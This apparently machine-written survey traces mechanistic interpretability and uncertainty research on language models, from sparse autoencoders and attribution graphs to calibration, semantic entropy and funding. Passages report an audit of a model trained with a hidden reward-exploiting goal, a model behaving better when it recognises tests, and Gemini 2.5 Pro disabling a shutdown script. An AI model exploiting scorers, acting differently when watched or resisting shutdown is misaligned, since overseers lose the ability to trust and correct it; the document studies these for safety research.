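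A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations $x$ and computes the strengths $f$ of a much larger number of features, then uses them to rebuild the activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1. The matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are also learned. Training minimises

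$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

where the first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations and the second penalises using many features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance.

The pentagon shows why the second term helps. If an activation comes from one feature, using that feature at strength 1 rebuilds it perfectly, with a penalty of $\lambda$. Using the feature's two neighbours at strength 1.62 each would be just as accurate, but the penalty would be $3.24\lambda$, so training favours the explanation with one feature.

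In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A year later, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, these results led to a burst of similar work elsewhere.

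A low loss doesn't prove that the model uses the features, since the loss measures only accuracy and sparsity. The method also assumes that activations are sums of features, which some researchers dispute. Researchers therefore have to change each feature and check the effect on the model, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of features.

### Attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders find features but not the connections between them. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular output. They used a relative of the autoencoder, called a transcoder, that predicts what a layer will output instead of rebuilding its activations. For a given prompt, they also held fixed where each attention head looks. The input to any feature $t$ is then a simple sum,

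$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t} + \text{error terms} + \text{constant},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of its connection to $t$. The graph has an arrow for each large term.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which contributed to the answer, Austin. To test this, they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. So the model was at least partly combining two facts, not just recalling a memorised answer.

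"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reported that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also cannot explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens, which is the central step in the account of induction heads.

### Using interpretability to audit models

In the 2021 call that Bergal and Beckstead published, Olah argued that this work could improve safety by helping auditors find problems that tests miss, including a system that behaves well only during training.

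His existing evidence was more modest and came from CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP related to religion, pregnancy, disability and mental health, and one neuron for Asian culture that made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Bias research usually focused on a few categories such as race and gender, so a standard test might have missed the concerns that researchers found by studying these neurons.

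Olah also explained why superposition makes it harder to audit a model for bias. An auditor can easily see the bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron. The connection is much harder to interpret when a neuron that responds to wheels, females and trees excites one that responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls.

Safety remained part of the field's identity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) wrote that the field differed from other research on models' internals in its safety motive and its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely.

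In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden goal. They trained the model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Sparse autoencoders helped. However, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that the auditors' data included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successes amounted to a sophisticated text search. That method would not work if a real hidden goal left no such documents.

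Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in 2025, is closer to what Olah had wanted. On existing alignment tests, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction $v$ in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted some multiple of it while the model ran:

$$x' = x - \alpha v.$$

The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Behavioural tests alone had been falsely reassuring, and changing the model's internals revealed this. An alternative explanation is that subtracting $v$ caused the rise because $v$ also contained something related to misbehaviour. The DeepMind team considered this unlikely but thought it important to check.

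### A community outside academic publishing

Mechanistic interpretability grew up apart from other research on the same models partly because of how its researchers communicated and why they joined. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, on the chat services Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Many came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Since 2021, many have entered the field through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. In *AI Interpretability*, MATS tells applicants that they might learn to find structures in a network that correspond to goals or dangerous capabilities, and then remove them.

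Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing interpretability research because a better understanding of models could also help developers build more dangerous ones. Others wanted closer contact with academics. In 2023, Lawrence Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, who had asked in 2022 whether Bayesian methods mattered for safety, discussed whether such research should be published.

Academics in natural language processing had been publishing studies of language models' internals since at least 2016. In 2018 they started their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, which quickly became one of the most popular at their conferences. They looked for grammar in attention patterns, linked single neurons to sentiment, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from a network's activations. Olah's approach had been new in computer vision, where most interpretability research used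 saliency maps, but in language research it mostly continued what others were doing.

When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, these specialists complained that their work was being ignored. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. Others complained that old methods were being reinvented. In his guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic interpretability researcher, had traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found two uses of it on neural networks from 2020. Researchers had also been applying sparse codes to language since at least 2018, well before Anthropic's first successful sparse autoencoders.

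The complaint was justified for several methods, and ignoring earlier work had practical consequences. For instance, specialists had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random networks than from trained ones, and had responded with better baselines. The newcomers' linear probes and autoencoders raised many of the same problems.

This judgement is less convincing when applied to the whole field. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them interact, and it excited the specialists too. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older community, credited the newcomers with making interpretability popular and bringing it energy and money, including millions of dollars from charities in the effective altruism movement. The newcomers were also unusually interested in how abilities develop during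 training, although the older community had studied this too. Many language researchers eventually adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work.

### Workshops and conferences

Searches of academic databases are a poor measure of the field's size. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science and found 960 works from 2024 for "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". They noted that the database leaves out blogs and forums, and that some researchers do this kind of work under other names.

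In July 2024, a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in Vienna accepted 93 papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) presented it as the first academic workshop in the field and a late sign that the field had gained legitimacy. The organisers, who included Chan and Nanda, acknowledged on the workshop's ICML page (2024) that industry and academia were working separately and using different terminology. The panel included Naomi Saphra, who with Wiegreffe published a criticism of the divide that year. Belinkov spoke on a panel at another 2024 meeting, part of NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series*.

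The ICML organisers also asked whether mechanistic methods could beat simpler ones in a fair comparison on a useful task. This was close to the benchmark approach that Olah and colleagues had set aside in 2020. Researchers could take the same paper to both the workshop and a main conference.

More meetings followed in 2025. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues brought the subject back to images with *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. NEMI (2025) held its second workshop in Boston that August. The main workshop moved to NeurIPS in December and attracted over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition at ICML in 2026.

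Researchers from different institutions had also begun to work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several non-profits. But the newcomers had mostly gone to general machine learning conferences and set up workshops there. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that they still rarely submitted to the specialised venues where language researchers had published similar work for years.

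### The turn to practical aims

As the field gained academic standing, some of its leading researchers gave up its original goal of completely reverse engineering AI models. Nanda, who by then led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Wiblin (2025) in July that he no longer expected to achieve it. In December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how his team had moved to problems where it could measure progress on current models.

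The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, usually judging a new version by how accurately it rebuilt activations with a given number of features. It later decided that it had learned little from these scores, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. Larger autoencoders also kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. On practical tasks, simpler methods often did as well or better. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, for example, autoencoder features did not beat ordinary steering. The team still considered them useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, but not enough to justify the field's investment in them.

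The DeepMind team now recommended starting with a "proxy task", a measurable test connected to a real safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first. In one of its own studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by its instructions to both finish a set of problems and allow the shutdown. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine the network's internals.

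As with other benchmarks, a method can do well on a proxy task and still fail at the real one. The team warned that a lie detector could do very well on a test by catching only models that openly plan to lie, and then miss a more careful deceiver. Uncertainty researchers had faced the same problem with the standard image corruptions they used as tests.

Some readers thought the change went too far. One argued that major discoveries are rarely predictable, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The DeepMind team accepted that this might be true and that some researchers should continue ambitious work, but thought it already attracted too many. Another commenter, who had helped write "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", thought the change was overdue. This commenter said the 2021 agenda had left out interpretability because of scepticism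 about mechanistic interpretability, and blamed the field's long attachment to mechanistic work partly on excessive admiration for Olah.

The disagreement between pragmatic and ambitious approaches was still unresolved in 2026, when Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the third workshop's programme around it.

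## Uncertainty studied inside language models, 2022 to 2026

While interpretability researchers argued over how far they could reverse engineer language models, uncertainty researchers began studying the same models. Language models suit both groups. They give a probability for every possible next token, so researchers can measure their calibration, and they can also state their confidence in words. Anyone with access to a model's weights can look for the activations that produce these estimates.

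### Anthropic's 2022 test

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported an early large test, run at Anthropic, of whether language models can judge what they know. The work was motivated by honesty, because a system cannot honestly report its confidence without that ability. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were co-authors, and the paper cites the softmax baseline, temperature scaling and the 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift.

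The largest model had 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, its probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse.

For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. They also trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. For each training question they sampled 30 answers, so a question with 20 right answers had a target of two thirds. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions on four kinds of question.

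| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Final word of a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |

This is close to the speech experiment that Amodei and his co-authors proposed in 2016. The predictor trained on trivia kept some of its ability to rank questions on other tasks, but often lost its calibration. On the story task, its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

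### Why further training harms calibration

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The first stage tends to produce calibrated models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offered an explanation. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, such as "Paris" in any wording, on a set of questions where its favoured meaning is right only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one group, its average loss is

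$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining minimises this kind of loss, so it should remove such easy mistakes. The Apple researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assumed without proof that pretraining finds these adjustments. To make them, the model also needs to have some information, before it writes the first word, about which answer it will give.

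Training for reward has a different optimum. If answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, a model that chooses them in those proportions is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. One that always chooses A is right 60% of the time, so putting all the probability on A maximises expected reward.

More than 650 experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues fitted this account. Nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many models with further training were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in pretrained models, presumably because a model can't predict its answer before working it out. Those pretrained models were underconfident, since the most common of 50 sampled answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50.

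Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured calibration in six open-weight models. On multiple-choice questions, further training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Using the chat format, which marks who wrote each part of a conversation, added another 2.7 points of calibration error.

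The format matters partly because the models gave an answer higher confidence when it was marked as their own than when a user offered it. Marking it as their own raised the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. A user can avoid some of this overconfidence by copying a model's answer into a new question and asking how likely it is to be right. Anthropic used an even simpler remedy in 2022, largely correcting the calibration of a model trained on human feedback with a single temperature of 2.5. But Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

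In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put much of the blame for confident falsehoods on benchmarks. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a model never loses points by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

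Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to score $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$, and should decline to answer.

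This argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't explain as well why they misstate their confidence. A model could guess on every question, because the scoring rewards guessing, and still report that it was only 30% sure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a simpler reason, which is that training improves what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration, so nothing prevents it from getting worse. Researchers had at least competed on calibration scores in the image benchmarks of 2017 to 2022.

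### Stated confidence in 2026

In 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models for an answer and a probability on each of 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were effectively unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives an average Brier score of

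$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was among the newest, so later releases are not always better calibrated.

Calibration also varied among later models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated.

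The gap between forecasts and results was far larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were badly stated. The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Part of the gap may come from how the list was made, since choosing problems for their high forecasts tends to select those the model has overestimated.

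The forecasts were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.714. Khaitan and colleagues cite the 2017 paper on temperature scaling and Anthropic's 2022 paper, but not the 2016 safety agenda or any work on Bayesian neural networks. Their scores also come from the benchmark tradition.

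### Semantic entropy

The group that did most to bring Bayesian deep learning to language models had to stop estimating uncertainty from a distribution over model weights. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explained that the best language models were rarely available as ensembles and were too large for approximate Bayesian inference, so they used the variation in a single model's answers. They cited both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" on why reliable uncertainty estimates matter.

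Variation in wording is misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their method therefore measures variation in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_c P(c \mid x)\ln P(c \mid x)$, where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of meaning $c$ for question $x$.

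In the simplest version, the probability of a meaning is its group's share of the answers. If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

Ten different wordings of "Paris" would have a semantic entropy of zero, whereas treating each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural).

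On trivia questions, a 30-billion-parameter model gave an average of 1.9 different meanings when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) then tested the method more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

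A fourth method scored 0.687 using a simple classifier trained to predict, from the model's final activations, whether an answer was right. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this kind of distributional shift because it needs no training examples of right and wrong answers.

Semantic entropy detects only mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one, and the disagreement reveals the mistake. If it had learned the wrong variant from its training data and named it ten times out of ten, the entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claimed to detect only "confabulations", answers that are wrong and arbitrary. They excluded systematic reasoning errors and systems that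 systematically mislead users, so the method doesn't address the deceptive systems that alignment researchers feared.

The grouping can also go wrong. When one answer gave the year of a product launch and others gave the exact date, the method counted two meanings and raised a false alarm. The researchers also withheld the reference passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes when they had the passages. The average of 0.790 is good evidence for the method on short factual questions, but it doesn't show how well it works when a model can look things up.

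Researchers also disagree about whether semantic entropy measures epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. The standard formula needs several networks to detect epistemic uncertainty, and semantic entropy uses only one. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classes semantic entropy as aleatoric, and describes the original version as lacking proper theoretical grounding. Farquhar and colleagues, however, attributed the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. Both descriptions are reasonable. A model that has never learned someone's birthday can spread its answers over many dates, and the formula then counts its lack of knowledge in the aleatoric term, which is meant for noise.

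Doctors have also tested semantic entropy on questions from a British obstetrics and gynaecology examination. In that 2025 study, listed in the Oxford group OATML's profile of its leader, *Yarin Gal*, the method identified uncertain answers better than perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities of the words.

### Reading uncertainty from activations

Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as sampling one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, asked whether a model's activations already contain the result. Gal was again among the authors. They computed semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions, labelled each question high or low, and fitted a linear probe,

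$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the model's activations at one token and $w$ and $b$ are fitted. After that, a single pass through the model is enough, and the probe can even make its prediction before the model has written anything.

On new datasets, these probes generally detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, but not as well as sampling. One likely reason they did better than the correctness probes is that what makes an answer correct varies by subject, while the model's uncertainty between answers may look similar across subjects. Adding a passage that contained the answer to each question lowered the predicted entropy. This test changed the model's input but did not directly intervene on its activations, so it shows that the probe tracks uncertainty but not that the model uses the direction the probe found.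 Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that many researchers nevertheless count probing as a mechanistic method.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a mechanism by which models regulate their confidence. They studied neurons that have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on which token the model predicts. Their co-authors included Neel Nanda and Yonatan Belinkov, who came from opposite sides of the earlier dispute over interpretability.

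The explanation lies in the model's last steps, where it divides its final activations by their overall size and then multiplies them by a matrix to get the logits. Split the activations into a part $u$ that affects the logits and a part $v$ that the matrix $W$ almost cancels. Ignoring some constants,

$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{W(u+v)}{\lVert u+v \rVert} \approx \frac{Wu}{\sqrt{\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2}}.$$

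These neurons add to $v$, which makes every logit smaller without changing their order. Suppose $u$ has length 3 and a neuron adds a $v$ of length 4. The divisor rises from 3 to 5, which has the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 5/3$. With two options and logits of 4 and 0, the model's confidence would fall from 98% to 92%. Some language models have thus learned a version of the correction that Guo and colleagues applied to already trained networks in 2017.

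To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the neurons at their average activation and measured the change in the model's predictions. They then repeated the test while holding the divisor constant, and most of the effect disappeared, as the explanation predicts. The neurons were also active in repeated text, where induction heads make a model very confident about the next token. The neurons lowered that confidence, which limits the loss when the repetition ends. This is good causal evidence about confidence in the next token, but it doesn't explain how a model judges whether a whole statement is true.

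### Familiar names and the default refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, again including Nanda, came closer to that question in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about films, cities, songs and sports players, and sorted the names by whether the models could answer. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that separated the two groups in all four categories. Some features were active on names the models could answer questions about, and others on names they could not.

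Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about people it could otherwise answer questions about, while strengthening a "known" feature made it produce made-up facts about people who did not exist. The autoencoders had been trained on the pretrained model, so the later chat training seems to have used a distinction that was already there.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the 2025 Anthropic study that introduced attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, found a similar arrangement and traced more of the circuit. Features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When Lindsey and colleagues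 activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model said that he played chess.

This circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. The graph suggested that recognising his name had suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not recall a suitable paper.

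Li and colleagues' objection to out-of-distribution detectors also applies here, because the model's own safeguard responds to how familiar a name is, not to whether the answer will be right. The interpretability work adds an account of where the mistake happens, which a benchmark score could not provide. But the evidence comes from selected prompts, so it does not establish what share of a model's false statements this circuit causes.

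### Sparse autoencoder probes on shifted data

If sparse autoencoders isolate a model's real concepts, a classifier built from a few of their features should keep working when the data change, whereas an ordinary probe might rely on accidents of its training set. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), using classifiers that detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team trained the classifiers on one collection of requests and tested them on others, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Amodei and colleagues had asked for the same kind of test in 2016.

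The ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, was almost perfect even on the shifted data. A classifier built from a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. One built from about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the shifted data, the reverse of what the team had hoped. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

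The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, and these too did worse on shifted data than probes trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore discarded some relevant information, so choosing better features could not have recovered all of it.

That result came from one task, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using 113 datasets. It compared autoencoder probes with standard methods and included separate tests for scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and covariate shift. The autoencoder probes performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

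Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A developer who already has labelled examples of harmful requests can train a linear probe directly, but an autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to label. This defence is fair and fits Olah's original hope of finding problems that no one had thought to test for. But accepting it means giving up the claim that autoencoder features would make more robust detectors, which is much easier to test than the claim that they help discover unknown concepts.

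### Singular learning theory

A smaller group has tried to use Bayesian statistics to study how a network's internal structure develops. They use singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe created for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions.

The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. It measures how quickly the volume of good solutions shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Around a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum behaves roughly like

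$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the acceptable range has a width of $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. For $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. A lower coefficient means a flatter and, in this sense, simpler solution. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. The corner-pixel weights that caused trouble for Bayesian networks on corrupted images are an example.

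The coefficient matters because of how a Bayesian posterior chooses between regions of weights. With $n$ training examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss there. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.30 and a coefficient of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.28 and a coefficient of 20. With 100 examples, the totals are about 76 and 120, so the posterior favours the simpler A. With 10,000 examples, they are about 3,092 and 2,984, and it favours the more accurate B. The posterior can therefore jump from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate.

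Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) made a local version of the coefficient practical to estimate. Their method samples weights near those of a trained network, using a noisy form of gradient descent, and measures how much the loss rises on average. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, applied it repeatedly during the training of a small two-layer language model. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, without specifying in advance what to look for, then examined the model in each stage. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then learned common phrases, and then developed the two kinds of attention head that form an induction circuit.

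The theory describes how a posterior changes as data are added, but developers train networks by gradient descent, and it is not settled how closely the two correspond. The estimates depend on the sampler's settings, a familiar difficulty in Bayesian deep learning. The coefficient doesn't identify an algorithm, so Hoogland and colleagues still needed ordinary interpretability methods to find out what the model had learned at each stage.

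Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). The theory can explain why training favours functions with low coefficients, but he argued that it does not explain why those functions should suit the real world, as they must for a network to generalise well. His criticism applies mainly to the theory as an account of generalisation, so researchers can still use the coefficient to find moments in training worth examining, provided that other methods confirm what changed.

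## Venues, funders and careers compared, 2021 to 2026

By 2026, researchers who studied calibration and those who studied circuits often worked on the same language models, but they still mostly met in different places, and funders asked different things of them. The table compares the three communities in 2016 and about a decade later. A dash means there is too little evidence to fill the cell.

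| Community | Venues | Typical evidence | Funders | How newcomers enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian deep learning, 2016 | ICML, NIPS and a new workshop at NIPS | A derivation from probability theory, then tests on standard datasets | Google and Qualcomm, for Gal's doctorate | Doctoral study |
| Bayesian deep learning, 2025–26 | — | Proofs about an approximation, then experiments | UK Alignment Project (invited proposals) | — |
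| Benchmark-driven uncertainty research, 2016 | — | Scores for separating familiar data from unfamiliar data | DeepMind, as an employer | — |
| Benchmark-driven uncertainty research, 2025–26 | — | Calibration and AUROC of language models' answers | US National Science Foundation, for work on unfamiliar data | — |
| Mechanistic interpretability, 2016 | No separate community yet | — | — | — |
| Mechanistic interpretability, 2025–26 | Its own workshop at NeurIPS and ICML, blogs and forums | Interventions on features and circuits, and results on practical tasks | Open Philanthropy and the UK Alignment Project (both invited proposals), and AI companies as employers | Mentoring programmes such as MATS |

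People enter the two fields by quite different routes. Gal, Farquhar and Hobbhahn all came to uncertainty research through doctorates. Mechanistic interpretability also recruits people before they start a doctorate. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who said it was the topic that most excited pre-doctoral researchers. They add that many elite universities have student societies that offer free meals and discussions of mechanistic interpretability and threats to human survival.

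### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a programme on AI safety with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), lists a planned budget of $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards this.

NSF's definition of a silent failure included both the 2016 worry about systems that report "unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution" and a worry that alignment researchers had developed since, about systems that competently achieve unintended objectives. NSF also said that safety might sometimes require reverse engineering a model to find unexpected behaviour that external testing would miss.

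NSF required applicants to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the assumptions about its environment under which it would be safe, and say how they would check. Russell and colleagues had described safety in much the same way in 2015. NSF also refused proposals that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy. This rule addressed Open Philanthropy's earlier worry about relabelled work in the 2015 grants.

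NSF announced the first awards in late 2023, with $10.9 million for 11 projects. At least five concerned distributional shift, unfamiliar data or uncertain environments. For example, a team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison planned to detect data from outside the normal distribution, and researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to study power systems under distributional shift. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had used an agent running a power grid to illustrate the same danger. None of the 11 project summaries mentions Bayesian neural networks or reverse engineering a model, though NSF had invited work on reverse engineering. The summaries are only a sentence or two long, so they may omit some of the methods used.

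The grant winners met other safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records that most of them came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery. It calls for cooperation between researchers in human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and formal methods. It does not list Bayesian deep learning or mechanistic interpretability among these fields.

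The report's research questions cover both subjects, including how to quantify the uncertainty of predictions rigorously and whether interpretability can help defend language models against attacks. The participants also pointed out that each new patient may be out-of-distribution for a medical model, which must then determine in each case whether its training applies. Control engineers and verification researchers had thus taken up much of what Amodei and colleagues asked for in 2016, including the link between detecting a problem and then acting safely.

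### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy made a much larger offer in early 2025. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it described 21 research areas and expected to spend roughly $40 million within five months. (The funder became Coefficient Giving (2025) that November.) Seven of the areas are under the heading of model transparency, and none of the 21 is named for uncertainty or calibration.

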